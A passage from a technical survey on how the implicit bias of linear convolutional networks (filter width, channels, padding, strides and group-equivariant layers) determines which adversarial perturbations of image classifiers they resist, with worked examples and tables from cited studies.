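Compared with the fully connected network, the convolutional one withstands perturbations 36% larger under Fourier-ℓ∞ and pixel-ℓ1 limits, but 10% smaller under ℓ2 and 18% smaller under pixel-ℓ∞ and Fourier-ℓ1. Its predictor only adds up the pixels, so it is vulnerable to uniform darkening. Darkening the whole image by 3 gives (2, 0, −2, 0), whose pixels sum to zero. No successful perturbation is smaller than this one in any of the five norms. For the one-pixel predictor, the corresponding perturbation sets the first pixel to zero.

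The convolutional network's perfect result under pixel-ℓ1 depends partly on this image. The best predictor against a pixel-ℓ1 attacker gives all pixels weights of equal size, each with the same sign as its pixel. All four pixels are positive here, so this predictor is the constant pattern.

### A few pixels changed strongly

Part of the pixel-ℓ1 result does generalise. Inverting the transform writes each pixel weight as a sum of waves,

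$$\beta_l=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_k\hat\beta_k\,e^{2\pi i kl/n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\beta\|_\infty\le\frac{\|\hat\beta\|_1}{\sqrt n},$$

because every wave factor has magnitude 1. Dividing the score by both sides shows that the smallest successful pixel-ℓ1 perturbation is at least √n times as large as the smallest successful Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation. The convolutional network makes the Fourier-ℓ∞ value as large as possible, and so it also gets the best guarantee that this inequality can give against changes to a few pixels. For a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels the factor is 32.

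The inequality holds with equality for all three predictors in the table (12 is twice 6, 8.8 twice 4.4, and 5 twice 2.5) because their waves all peak at the first pixel. When the waves do not all peak at the same pixel, a predictor can resist much larger perturbations than the inequality guarantees, and the ranking can reverse. Take x = (3, 3, 2, −2), whose strongest coefficient is again the constant one, with magnitude 3. The Fourier-ℓ1 solution, (1, 1, 1, 1)/6, resists pixel-ℓ1 perturbations smaller than 6, while the ℓ2 solution, x/26, resists them up to 8.67. A bias towards few frequencies therefore guarantees a minimum robustness to few-pixel perturbations, but does not always make a network more robust to them than a fully connected one.

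Faghri and colleagues' comment on few-pixel changes conflicts with this inequality. They correctly note that a perturbation can fool the trained network only if its strength at some frequency exceeds the network's maximal radius, but then write that perturbations with a small pixel-ℓ1 norm satisfy this condition. Applied to δ, the inequality gives |δ̂_k| ≤ ‖δ‖₁/√n at every frequency, so a perturbation with a small pixel-ℓ1 norm is weak at all of them and fails the condition. In his thesis, Faghri rephrased the remark to refer to the number of changed pixels, adding that perturbations confined to a few pixels can be dense in the Fourier domain. This is true, but a change of size c to one pixel has strength only c/√n at each frequency.

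In the worked example, a one-pixel attack on the convolutional network's predictor has to lower a pixel by 12, for instance from 5 to −7, for the Fourier coefficients of the change to reach 6. An attacker who can change one pixel by any amount will eventually succeed, but the attack may be impossible if pixel values must stay within a fixed range.

### Every pixel changed slightly

Predictors with few frequencies spread their weight over many pixels, and attackers who can change every pixel slightly benefit from this. Suppose that β has s non-zero Fourier coefficients. Then ‖β̂‖₁ is at most √s times ‖β‖₂, and the bound on the largest pixel weight becomes ‖β‖∞ ≤ √(s/n) ‖β‖₂. Since ‖β‖₂² is never more than ‖β‖∞‖β‖₁,

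$$\|\beta\|_1\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{s}}\;\|\beta\|_2 .$$

The smallest successful pixel-ℓ∞ perturbation is therefore at most √(s/n) times the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation. With n = 4 and s = 1, this factor is 1/2, which matches the ℓ∞ value of 3 and the ℓ2 value of 6 in the table. For a 32 by 32 image and a single active frequency, the ℓ∞ value is 1/32 of the ℓ2 value, the largest gap possible at that size. For a predictor that uses one pixel, the two values are equal.

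Sparsity also makes the network vulnerable to attacks concentrated on one frequency. With s active coefficients, the smallest successful Fourier-ℓ1 perturbation is at most s times the size of the smallest successful Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation, and the two are the same size when s = 1.

The strength of these bounds depends on the number of training examples. With m examples, at least one separator of smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm combines at most m sampled waves, a standard property of ℓ1 problems. Each wave in a real vector occupies at most two coefficients, so s need not exceed 2m. With three examples of 100 pixels each, s is at most 6, and the pixel-ℓ∞ value is at most about a quarter of the ℓ2 value. When there are at least half as many examples as pixels, the 2m limit no longer guarantees any sparsity, and the weakness may be much milder.

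The comparison with a fully connected network also depends on the data. If the classes differ by a faint change across the whole image, the ℓ2 solution is also spread over many pixels. In the worked example, its pixel-ℓ∞ value is 3.67, closer to the convolutional network's 3 than to the one-pixel predictor's 5.

### Three or more layers

Faghri and colleagues stated their corollary only for two layers. With more layers, ‖β̂‖_(2/L) is not a norm, so it cannot be the dual of any perturbation norm, and the lemma does not apply.

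The penalty ‖β̂‖_(2/L) still gives a lower bound on robustness. If ‖β̂‖_(2/L) equals 1, every |β̂_k| is at most 1, and raising such a number to a power below 1 cannot make it smaller. Summing over k then gives ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ 1, and by scaling, ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ ‖β̂‖_(2/L) for every β. A predictor whose smallest training score is 1 therefore resists every perturbation whose Fourier-ℓ∞ norm is less than 1/‖β̂‖_(2/L). A small penalty guarantees some robustness, but the predictor with the smallest penalty need not be the most robust.

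Deep networks can also stop at a stationary point with a large penalty. For x = (5, 3, 1, 3), one such point is β = (¼, 0, −¼, 0), which uses only the slow cycle. Its smallest successful perturbations have sizes 2, 4, 4, 2.83 and 2, in the order of the table's columns, and each is below the smallest value in its column. A three-layer network can reach this predictor if its starting weights favour the slow cycle strongly enough.

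### A test on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested this corollary by comparing a trained two-layer network with a solver's optimum. They drew inputs with 100 entries from a standard normal distribution and labelled them with a random linear classifier. The ratio of input entries to examples ranged from 1 to 32, so the smallest training sets had about three examples. They repeated each setting with three random seeds and trained for 10,000 steps, tuning the step size between 0.00001 and 50.

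They measured robustness by calculating the margin from β. They also attacked the training set with perturbations of increasing size and recorded the largest size that caused no errors, as researchers usually do for nonlinear networks. A linear classifier trained with an explicit, very small penalty on ‖β̂‖₁ came close to the solver's answer. The two-layer convolutional network approached it more slowly, which left the small gap in robustness.

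In his thesis, Faghri looked for the cause of this gap. He checked the scaling of the Fourier transform and the convolution code, and switched from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, but found no error. The gap depended on the step size and on the scale of the starting weights. With two-entry inputs he could remove it by tuning that scale, but with 100 entries a good scale was harder to find. He suggested that the cause might be too little training or a condition missing from the original theorem. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because a run that is still converging and a run that converges to a slightly different limit look alike after 10,000 steps.

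The test inputs also lack the characteristic frequencies of photographs, because the standard normal distribution they are drawn from has the same form in pixel and Fourier coordinates. Faghri and colleagues compared the convolutional network with the optimum only under the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, so their experiment supports the predicted gain but does not test the predicted weakness to pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations.

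### Compared with adversarial training

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which replaces each training example with its worst-case perturbed version, up to a perturbation size chosen in advance. Faghri and colleagues found that, for linear classifiers under pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations, adversarial training reached the maximally robust classifier only when they set this size to the largest that any linear classifier could resist. At far larger sizes, adversarial training produces a classifier that gives every input the more common label.

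The chosen size also changes the implicit bias. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for logistic regression on suitably separable data, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to a robust max-margin direction that depends on the perturbation size. For pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations of size c, this is the direction of the shortest β, in Euclidean length, that satisfies

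$$y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i-c\,\|\beta\|_1\ge 1\quad\text{for every } i .$$

For the image (5, 3, 1, 3), the solution comes from subtracting c from every pixel and setting negative results to zero. With c = 0, it is the ℓ2 solution, which withstands pixel-ℓ∞ changes up to 3.67. With c = 1, it is proportional to (4, 2, 0, 2) and withstands changes up to 4. For c from 3 to just below 5, it uses only the first pixel and withstands changes up to 5, the maximum. Convergence to the limit is also slow here, with an error of order ln ln T / ln T after T steps.

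The two-layer convolutional network reaches its maximal robustness radius without anyone having to specify that radius beforehand, but only for Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations. Someone concerned about pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations would need another method.

### Beyond the training images

Corollary 2 guarantees robustness within a radius around each training image. That radius may be small, since no classifier can withstand perturbations larger than half the distance between the two closest images with different labels. The corollary also does not cover accuracy on new images or their distance from the decision boundary. Faghri and colleagues leave these questions to analyses that make assumptions about the data distribution.

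Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, provide such an analysis for linear classifiers. They bound the error on perturbed test inputs for predictors that maximise the robust margin on the training set, measured with either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of β. Earlier work had recommended the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the better choice also depends on how many entries of the inputs and of the true classifier are non-zero:

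- If the true classifier uses few pixels and the inputs use most of them, the ℓ1 bound is better with or without an attack.
- If both use few pixels, the two bounds are similar without an attack, and the ℓ1 bound becomes better as perturbations grow.
- If the true classifier uses most pixels and the inputs use few, the ℓ2 bound is better even under attack.
- If both use most pixels, the ℓ2 bound is slightly better without an attack, and the two become similar as perturbations grow.

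The Fourier transform preserves lengths and inner products, so the same reasoning should carry over to frequencies, up to constant factors. A bias towards a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm would then help against Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations of new images when the true classifier depends on few frequencies. This bias could do worse than the ℓ2 bias when the true classifier depends on most frequencies and the images contain few frequencies.

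Tsilivis and colleagues also used simulations with Gaussian data to compare plain linear models with diagonal networks, in which each pixel's weight is the difference between two squares. Both can express the same classifiers, and without perturbations they had similar gaps between training and test accuracy. When training and testing used pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations, the diagonal networks had the smaller gap. A two-layer convolutional network has a similar multiplicative structure in its frequencies, so the closest analogue for it would be a test with Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations.

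## Linear networks with small filters, several channels and padding

The corollary about Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations requires filters as long as the input. Image classifiers usually have several filters in each layer, each only a few pixels wide, and often pad the image at its edges instead of wrapping around. Each of these choices changes the representation cost, and therefore which perturbations training on clean images protects against.

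Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out this cost for a two-layer linear network. The first layer is a circular convolution with a filter u of width K, and the last is a fully connected vector v of n weights. Because v is unrestricted, the network can express every linear predictor β at any K. But a short filter has only K free weights, so its n Fourier coefficients cannot vary independently, and the argument that treated each frequency separately no longer works.

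### From one pixel to full width

With K = 1 the filter is a single number u. The convolution, divided by √n as before, multiplies the whole image by u/√n. To express β, the last layer must therefore be √n β/u, and the squared weights add up to

$$u^2+\frac{n\|\beta\|_2^2}{u^2}\ \ge\ 2\sqrt n\,\|\beta\|_2 ,$$

with equality when the two terms are equal. Writing R_K(β) for the cost at width K, this gives R₁(β) = 2√n‖β‖₂. Up to a constant, it is the penalty of a fully connected network. At the other extreme, the calculation for full-width filters gave Rₙ(β) = 2‖β̂‖₁.

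The cost can only fall as the filter widens. A filter of width K is also a filter of width K + 1 whose last weight is zero, so every way of expressing β with the narrow filter remains available with the wide one. For widths in between, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved two pairs of bounds:

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac nK}\,\|\beta\|_2\le R_K(\beta)\le 2\sqrt n\,\|\beta\|_2,\qquad 2\|\hat\beta\|_1\le R_K(\beta)\le 2\sqrt{\lceil n/K\rceil}\,\|\hat\beta\|_1 .$$

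The first pair of bounds is tight for small K and the second for large K. They state that their results extend to two-dimensional images. For a 3 by 3 filter on a 32 by 32 image, K is 9 and n is 1024, so the cost stays within a factor of 3 of a multiple of the ℓ2 norm. The corresponding factor for the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is about 11.

### Two-pixel filters

At K = 2 there is a formula, though not a closed form. A filter (c₀, c₁) has squared Fourier coefficients proportional to 1 + α cos(2πk/n), where α = 2c₀c₁/(c₀² + c₁²). The last layer must supply β̂_k divided by the filter's coefficient, and minimising over α gives

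$$R_2(\beta)=2\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_{k}\frac{|\hat\beta_k|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi k/n)}}\ .$$

With equal filter weights (α = 1), the network can represent low frequencies with a small weight norm but cannot represent the highest frequency, and opposite weights (α = −1) reverse this pattern. Neighbouring frequencies always require similar norms, so a two-pixel filter can favour a band of frequencies but not a single frequency.

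In the two-example training set from earlier, x = (2, 1, 1, 0). For a fixed α, a predictor that scores 1 on x must have a sum of squared weights of at least 2√n / √(‖x‖² + α x·x⁺), where x⁺ is x shifted by one pixel. The expression under the second root is 6 + 3α, so α = 1 is best and β is (5, 5, 3, 3)/18. This is a rescaled copy of x, blurred across neighbouring pixels, with no alternating component. If neighbouring pixels had mostly opposite signs, the best α would be −1 and the predictor would contain mostly high frequencies. Yun and colleagues had already found the same switch for gradient descent on a single example. Jagadeesan and colleagues state the rule with a reversed copy of x instead of a shifted one, but their formula gives the shifted copy.

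### Why extra output channels change nothing

Most convolutional layers apply several filters in parallel, each producing an output channel. The last layer has a separate set of n weights for each channel, and β is the sum of the channels' contributions. For greyscale images, which have one input channel, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that adding output channels does not lower the cost, for any filter width.

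They stack the filters U and the last-layer weights V into one matrix and multiply it by its own transpose:

$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}U\\V\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}U^\top & V^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries of Z sum to the total squared weight, and β̂ depends linearly on the block UVᵀ. With C output channels, Z has rank at most C. Dropping this rank condition leaves a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, subject to linear constraints. Standard solvers handle it efficiently. The program does not depend on C, so its value is a lower bound on the cost for every C.

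The proof shows that one channel already reaches this bound. At an optimum, the last-layer coefficient of every channel at frequency k is a common multiplier λ_k times the conjugate of that channel's filter coefficient. Therefore

$$\hat\beta_k=\lambda_k\sum_{c}|\hat u_{c,k}|^2 ,$$

and β depends on the filters only through their total power at each frequency. One filter with the same total power can replace them all at the same total weight. A full-width filter can do this by taking a square root at each frequency. For short filters, the difficulty is to find a replacement that is no wider than the originals. Take the two-pixel filters (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their squared weights add up to 3 and the products of their neighbouring weights to 1. The filter (1.62, 0.62) matches both totals, so it has the same power at every frequency. In general, Jagadeesan and colleagues write each filter as a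 polynomial whose coefficients are the weights. The roots of the polynomial for the combined power come in pairs α and 1/α, and the new filter takes one root from each pair.

Pilanci and Ergen had shown this independence only above a threshold number of channels that could be as large as the size of the data set. The exact result also shows that R_K is a norm for every K, which is required for the duality argument.

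### The perturbations each width resists

Since R_K is a norm, the separator with the smallest R_K is the maximally robust classifier for perturbations measured in the dual norm. The score of the network on a perturbation δ is the inner product of v with the filtered δ. For a given filter, this is largest when v points in the same direction as the filtered δ. Up to a constant, the dual norm is therefore

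$$\|\delta\|_{(K)}=\max\{\,\|u\star\delta\|_2:\ u\text{ has width }K,\ \|u\|_2=1\,\},$$

using convolution without the √n. A perturbation is large in this norm if some short filter of unit length can amplify it strongly. At K = 1 this is the ℓ2 norm, and at K = n it is √n times the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. At K = 2 it is the square root of ‖δ‖₂² + |δ·δ⁺|, so perturbations whose neighbouring pixels agree, or consistently disagree, count as larger.

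Changing one pixel by c has size c at every width K, while a uniform change of the same Euclidean length has size √K c. As K grows, the guaranteed Euclidean radius therefore shrinks for patterns concentrated in one frequency, relative to changes that contain many frequencies.

The table lists the cheapest predictor at three widths for the two-example training set, with its smallest successful perturbation in each norm.

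| Filter width | Cheapest β | Cost | Fourier-ℓ∞ | Pixel-ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Pixel-ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1, 0)/6 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 3 | 2.45 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (5, 5, 3, 3)/18 | 1.33 | 1.66 | 3.6 | 2.18 | 1.13 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/4 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In this example the two-pixel filter falls between the extremes in every column. The bounds on R_K limit how far any data set can depart from this pattern. At width K, the predictor that fits the data with the smallest R_K has an ℓ2 margin at least 1/√K times the largest possible, which is a third for 3 by 3 filters. On a 32 by 32 image, the same predictor is guaranteed only about one eleventh of the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. By these guarantees, a linear network with small filters is closer to a fully connected network than to the full-width convolutional network.

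These statements concern the cheapest predictor, which gradient descent need not reach, as Vardi and colleagues' four-pixel example showed.

### Filter width treats low and high frequencies alike

Suppose n is even and we multiply the entries of the filter, the last layer and β by the alternating signs 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Entry m of β is a sum of products u_j v_{m−j}, and the signs at positions j and m − j multiply to the sign at position m. Wrapping around shifts an index by n, which is even, so the signs stay the same. The changed weights therefore produce the changed β.

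Multiplying by alternating signs shifts every Fourier coefficient by n/2 places, so the constant pattern becomes the alternating one and slow waves become fast ones. The filter keeps its width because zeros remain zeros, and the sum of squared weights does not change. β and its high-frequency counterpart therefore require the same minimum sum of squared weights at every filter width. In the formula for two-pixel filters, the sign change only replaces α with −α. The same reasoning applies to any number of channels and layers.

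This symmetry also holds during training. If we alternate the signs of the pixels in every training image and of the starting weights, gradient descent repeats the original run step by step with the signs changed. Both versions of the starting weights are equally likely if they are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero. Filter width alone therefore cannot make a linear network prefer high frequencies. If small filters do so, as Caro and colleagues claim, there must be another cause. It could be the training images, or it could be nonlinearity, because alternating the signs in a hidden layer changes which units a ReLU sets to zero.

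### Colour images

For a colour image, the predictor is an n by 3 matrix with one column each for red, green and blue. The number of output channels C now matters, because each one contributes a matrix of rank at most K. With R input channels, the network can express every predictor only if KC is at least the smaller of n and R. For instance, a network with 1 by 1 filters and one output channel has to use the same mixture of colours at every pixel.

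With enough output channels the cost again equals a semidefinite program that does not depend on C. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved this for C ≥ RK, which means 27 channels for 3 by 3 filters on colour images, and conjectured that C ≥ R is enough. Both extremes have closed forms:

- At K = 1 with C at least the smaller of R and n, the cost is 2√n times the nuclear norm of the matrix, the sum of its singular values. This favours predictors that use few distinct mixtures of colours.
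- At full width, with any number of output channels, the cost is twice the sum over frequencies of the Euclidean length of the three colour coefficients. This favours few active frequencies, but once a frequency is active it costs relatively little to use it in all three colours.

By duality, the network with the smallest weight norm at full filter width is maximally robust to an attacker with a limit on the strength of each frequency, combined across all colours. At K = 1, the limit is instead on the largest Euclidean length of any mixture of the three colour layers, with mixing weights whose squares sum to 1. By this measure, a perturbation with the same pattern in every colour is √3 times as large as one with three orthogonal patterns of equal strength and the same total length.

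### Tests on digits and photographs

Jagadeesan and colleagues tested these results on gradient descent, although their theorems cover only the minimum-weight solutions. They trained two-layer networks to tell 0s from 1s on 128 images from MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and stopped when the exponential loss reached 10⁻⁶. They then rescaled the weights so that the smallest training score was 1 and recorded the sum of squared weights, which is an upper bound on the representation cost. The table shows their results for eight output channels, with means over ten runs for the linear network and medians over five for the ReLU networks.

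| Network | 1×1 | 3×3 | 8×8 | 16×16 | 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.28 | 4.50 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.72 |
| ReLU, no constant terms | 11.42 | 5.16 | 3.97 | 3.74 | 3.50 |
| ReLU with constant terms | 10.58 | 4.95 | 3.88 | 3.70 | 3.44 |

The cost falls as the filters widen in every row of the table, mostly between 1×1 and 3×3. Changing the number of channels between one and eight made almost no difference, even with ReLU units, which the proof does not cover. One of the five ReLU runs with 1×1 filters ended at 109.47 and the other four at 11.41. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute the higher value to a stationary point that is not a local minimum, and they report medians to keep such runs from affecting the comparison.

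The linear networks had not reached the minimum either. The exact minima are 9.32 for 1×1 filters and 2.10 for full-width filters. The paper's text swaps these two values, which must be an error because the minimum never rises with filter width. Training ended about 10% above the minimum for 1×1 filters and 30% above it for full-width filters, which Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute to slow convergence. Even so, the predictors became sparser in frequency as the filters widened, as expected. They used many frequencies with 1×1 filters, were somewhat sparse with 3×3 filters, and were very sparse with full-width filters.

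In another experiment, each digit was in the corner of an otherwise blank 112 by 112 image. With small filters, the predictor β had non-zero weights only around the digit. With wide filters, it repeated a pattern across the whole image, so an attacker can change the score by altering pixels that were blank in every training image. At a stationary point, β is a weighted sum of the training images, blurred by the filter's correlation with itself, so its non-zero weights can extend at most K − 1 pixels beyond the digit in each direction.

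The colour-image experiments used cars and dogs from CIFAR-10, with 512 training images according to the main text and 256 according to the appendix. With 3×3 filters, the sum of squared weights was 215 with one output channel and 183, or 15% lower, with two, three, four or eight. With 1×1 filters it was about 246 for every number of channels, as one would expect if the predictor with the smallest sum uses a single mixture of colours. At full width with three output channels, training reached 114.85, which is 39% above the exact minimum of 82.85 and a larger gap than any on MNIST.

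None of these experiments included adversarial attacks on a network. They support the predicted penalties, but the link from the penalties to robustness rests on the duality argument.

### Depth and sparse connections

The widening argument works at any depth, since a narrow filter is a wide filter with zeros at the extra positions. A linear network with L layers and small filters that computes β therefore has a sum of squared weights of at least L Σ|β̂_k|^(2/L), the minimum for full-width filters. Stacking layers also widens the filter they compute together, and sixteen layers of three-pixel filters are enough to cover 32 pixels in one dimension.

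With 1×1 filters, a deep network is a fully connected linear network acting on the colours. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) gives its penalty as the nuclear norm for two layers and a power of the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm for L > 2 layers. This quasi-norm applies the ℓ_(2/L) formula to the singular values. Greater depth strengthens the bias towards few colour mixtures but adds no bias towards few frequencies. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) credits the Schatten result for fully connected networks to Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*.

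Dai and colleagues also identified the representation cost of certain sparse linear convolutional networks and of residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. They then asked, conversely, which penalties on β can be the representation cost of some architecture, including ℓp norms, group norms and the elastic net (a mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties). This matters for designing robust networks because a penalty that is a norm determines, by duality, which perturbations the network resists best.

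Comparing two networks with the same local connections isolates the effect of weight sharing. In a network with 1×1 filters, each hidden unit is connected to one pixel, all units share one weight, and the penalty is the ℓ2 norm. If each unit instead has its own weight, the network is a two-layer diagonal network acting on pixels, and the penalty is 2‖β‖₁. The first penalty favours ℓ2 robustness, and the second favours pixel-ℓ∞ robustness.

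### Without wrap-around

The opposite edges of a photograph do not join, so practical networks either pad the image with zeros or let the output shrink. With zero padding, convolution mixes frequencies and no longer just multiplies each wave by a number, so the network does not reduce to separate chains of weights. For example, the filter (1, 1) turns the constant image (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 1), which contains every frequency, because the filter reaches past the edge at the last position. When Jagadeesan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with zero padding and three output channels, the sum of squared weights rose by 5% for 3×3 filters and by 25% for 20×20 filters. With two or more output channels, the sum still varied little.

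Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks without padding and with one filter per layer. Here the output of a layer shrinks, and β follows from multiplying polynomials. Filters (a, b) and (c, d) on a three-pixel input give

$$(ax+b)(cx+d)=ac\,x^2+(ad+bc)\,x+bd ,\qquad \beta=(ac,\ ad+bc,\ bd).$$

The layers' Fourier coefficients still multiply, because they are the values of these polynomials at suitable points on the unit circle. But the last layer now has fewer weights than the image has pixels, so dividing β̂ by the filter's Fourier coefficients may not give the Fourier coefficients of any last layer of that size.

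The three-pixel network can express β = (A, B, C) only if the quadratic has real roots, which requires B² ≥ 4AC. Neither the constant pattern (1, 1, 1) nor the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1) meets this condition. The closest predictor to (1, 1, 1) that the network can express is (2, 4, 2)/3, in which both layers use the filter (1, 1) up to scale. Kohn and colleagues proved that a network of one-dimensional filters that move one pixel at a time can express every filter of the combined length if and only if at most one layer has an even filter width. Using three-pixel filters in every layer therefore does not restrict which filters of the combined length the network can express.

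Even when a network without wrap-around can represent β, the cost of β can differ from its cost with wrap-around. On four pixels without wrap-around, (1, 1, 1, 1) is the product of the filter (1, 1) and the last layer (1, 0, 1), and its cost is 4, leaving out the √n scaling. With wrap-around, the same filter and a last layer of four halves give 2.83. Without wrap-around, each end pixel lies under only one filter position instead of two, so a constant β needs an uneven last layer and loses some of its advantage.

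Kohn and colleagues also found that, for a smooth convex loss on β, the gradient vanishes only at global minima or at points where two layers' polynomials share a factor. They therefore expect gradient descent to favour repeated filters, or filters containing repeated parts, even when a better predictor exists. Training can stop at different predictors in two architectures that express the same set of predictors, such as those with filter widths (3, 2, 2) and (4, 2).

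### Strides and two-dimensional filters

A filter with stride s moves s pixels at a time. Kohn and colleagues showed that a stride above one in any layer but the last restricts the predictors much more severely, to a set of lower dimension, provided the last filter has more than one weight. With five pixels, a three-pixel filter of stride 2 and a two-pixel last layer, every β must satisfy an equation, which rules out (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Equal filter weights give (1, 1, 2, 1, 1), because the two filter positions overlap on the middle pixel. After a stride of 2, the next layer acts on the image as a filter with gaps between its weights. It responds identically to the constant and the alternating pattern, so only the first filter can respond differently to them.

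For images, stacking two or more filters that are wider than one pixel in both directions, without padding, also restricts which predictors the network can represent, even at stride one, because most polynomials in two variables do not factor. Two 2×2 filters on a 3×3 image can reach only a seven-dimensional set in the nine-dimensional space of predictors. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) reports that almost every combined filter such a network can produce has only one factorisation into layer filters, apart from rescaling and possibly reordering the layers. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces such a combined filter is therefore L(‖w₁‖‖w₂‖⋯‖w_L‖)^(2/L), where w₁, …, w_L are its layer filters.

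Robustness guarantees are harder to obtain in these cases. The three-pixel network can represent each single-pixel predictor but not their sum, (1, 1, 1). The cost is therefore finite for each predictor and infinite for the sum, which violates the triangle inequality, so the duality argument does not apply.

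## Linear networks built on other symmetries, such as rotations and reflections

When an image shifts cyclically, the output of a circular convolution shifts with it. Group-equivariant convolutional networks have the same property for other transformations, such as rotations and reflections. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem about full-width linear convolutional networks to this larger family. Some of the Fourier coefficients then become matrices, and the bias towards few frequencies becomes a bias towards low-rank matrices.

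### The six symmetries of a triangle

A group is a set of transformations in which applying any two in sequence has the same effect as applying one member of the set. One member changes nothing, and every member can be undone by a member of the set. The circular shifts of a row of n pixels form a group with n members.

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: leaving it alone (1), rotating it by 120 degrees (r), rotating it by 240 degrees (r²), a reflection (a), and the combinations ar and ar², where ar means rotating first and then reflecting. Reflecting first and then rotating gives ra, which equals ar² rather than ar, so the order matters. A group in which the order never matters, such as the group of shifts, is called commutative.

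The input to the network is a vector x with one entry for each member of the group, so here it has six entries. Comparing a picture with a fixed filter in each of the six orientations would produce such a vector. Group convolution with a filter w then computes

$$(x\star w)(u)=\sum_{v\in G}x(uv)\,w(v),$$

where G is the group and uv is the member that results from combining u and v. For shifts, uv is the sum of two positions, and the formula describes the sliding sum of an ordinary convolutional layer. A full-width filter has one weight for every member of the group. The linear network of Lawrence and colleagues has L − 1 such layers followed by a fully connected layer, so its score is again β·x for a single linear predictor β.

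### Why some coefficients are matrices

A sampled wave assigns a number to each shift, and the number for two successive shifts is the product of their numbers. A representation of a group generalises this by assigning a matrix ρ(u) to every member u, with ρ(uv) = ρ(u)ρ(v). A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into smaller ones.

Single numbers are not enough for the triangle. They can be multiplied in any order, so the rule ra = ar² would force ρ(r) = ρ(r)², and the rotation would have to receive the number 1. Only two assignments of numbers are left. The trivial representation gives 1 to every symmetry, and the sign representation gives 1 to the rotations and −1 to the reflections. Neither can tell one rotation from another. The third irreducible representation does so by assigning to each symmetry the 2×2 matrix that moves the points of the plane accordingly:

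$$\rho(r)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(a)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The group Fourier transform of β adds up these matrices, weighted by the entries of β:

$$\hat\beta(\rho)=\sum_{u\in G}\beta(u)\,\rho(u).$$

For the triangle it yields two scalar coefficients and one 2×2 matrix, which together have six entries, the same as the number of weights. With the symmetries in the order 1, r, r², a, ar, ar², the predictor (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has both scalar coefficients equal to 1 and the identity as its matrix. For (2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1), both scalar coefficients are zero and the matrix has a 6 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

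The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of them that are non-zero. The identity matrix has rank two and the second matrix has rank one.

The transform turns group convolution into matrix multiplication. Multiplying out the layers therefore gives

$$\hat\beta(\rho)=\hat w_L(\rho)\cdots\hat w_2(\rho)\,\hat w_1(\rho)$$

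for each irreducible representation ρ. Each representation has its own chain of weights, as each frequency did before. Within one matrix, however, the entries of different layers mix, and the order of the factors matters.

### From few frequencies to low rank

Lawrence and colleagues proved that training with the exponential loss leads, in direction, to a first-order stationary point of

$$\min_\beta\ \Big(\sum_\rho d_\rho\sum_i \sigma_i(\hat\beta(\rho))^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

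Here d_ρ is the number of rows of the matrices in ρ, and σ_i are the singular values. The objective is the 2/L-Schatten norm of the Fourier matrices, the same kind of penalty as for deep linear networks with 1×1 filters. If every representation is one-dimensional, the singular values are the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients and the formula reduces to ‖β̂‖_(2/L).

For two layers, the representation cost explains the form of the penalty. Among all pairs of matrices with a given product M, the smallest sum of squared entries is twice the sum of the singular values of M. Adding up the representations gives a cost of (2/|G|) Σ d_ρ Σ σ_i, where |G| is the number of members of the group. If two predictors have equal Euclidean length and use only the 2×2 matrix, one with two equal singular values has a 41% higher representation cost in a two-layer network than one of rank one. With three layers,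 its sum of σ_i^(2/3) is 59% larger.

The penalty also depends on the size of the representation. In a two-layer network, the penalty is √d times as large for a predictor that uses one direction of a d×d matrix as for a predictor of the same length that uses a scalar coefficient.

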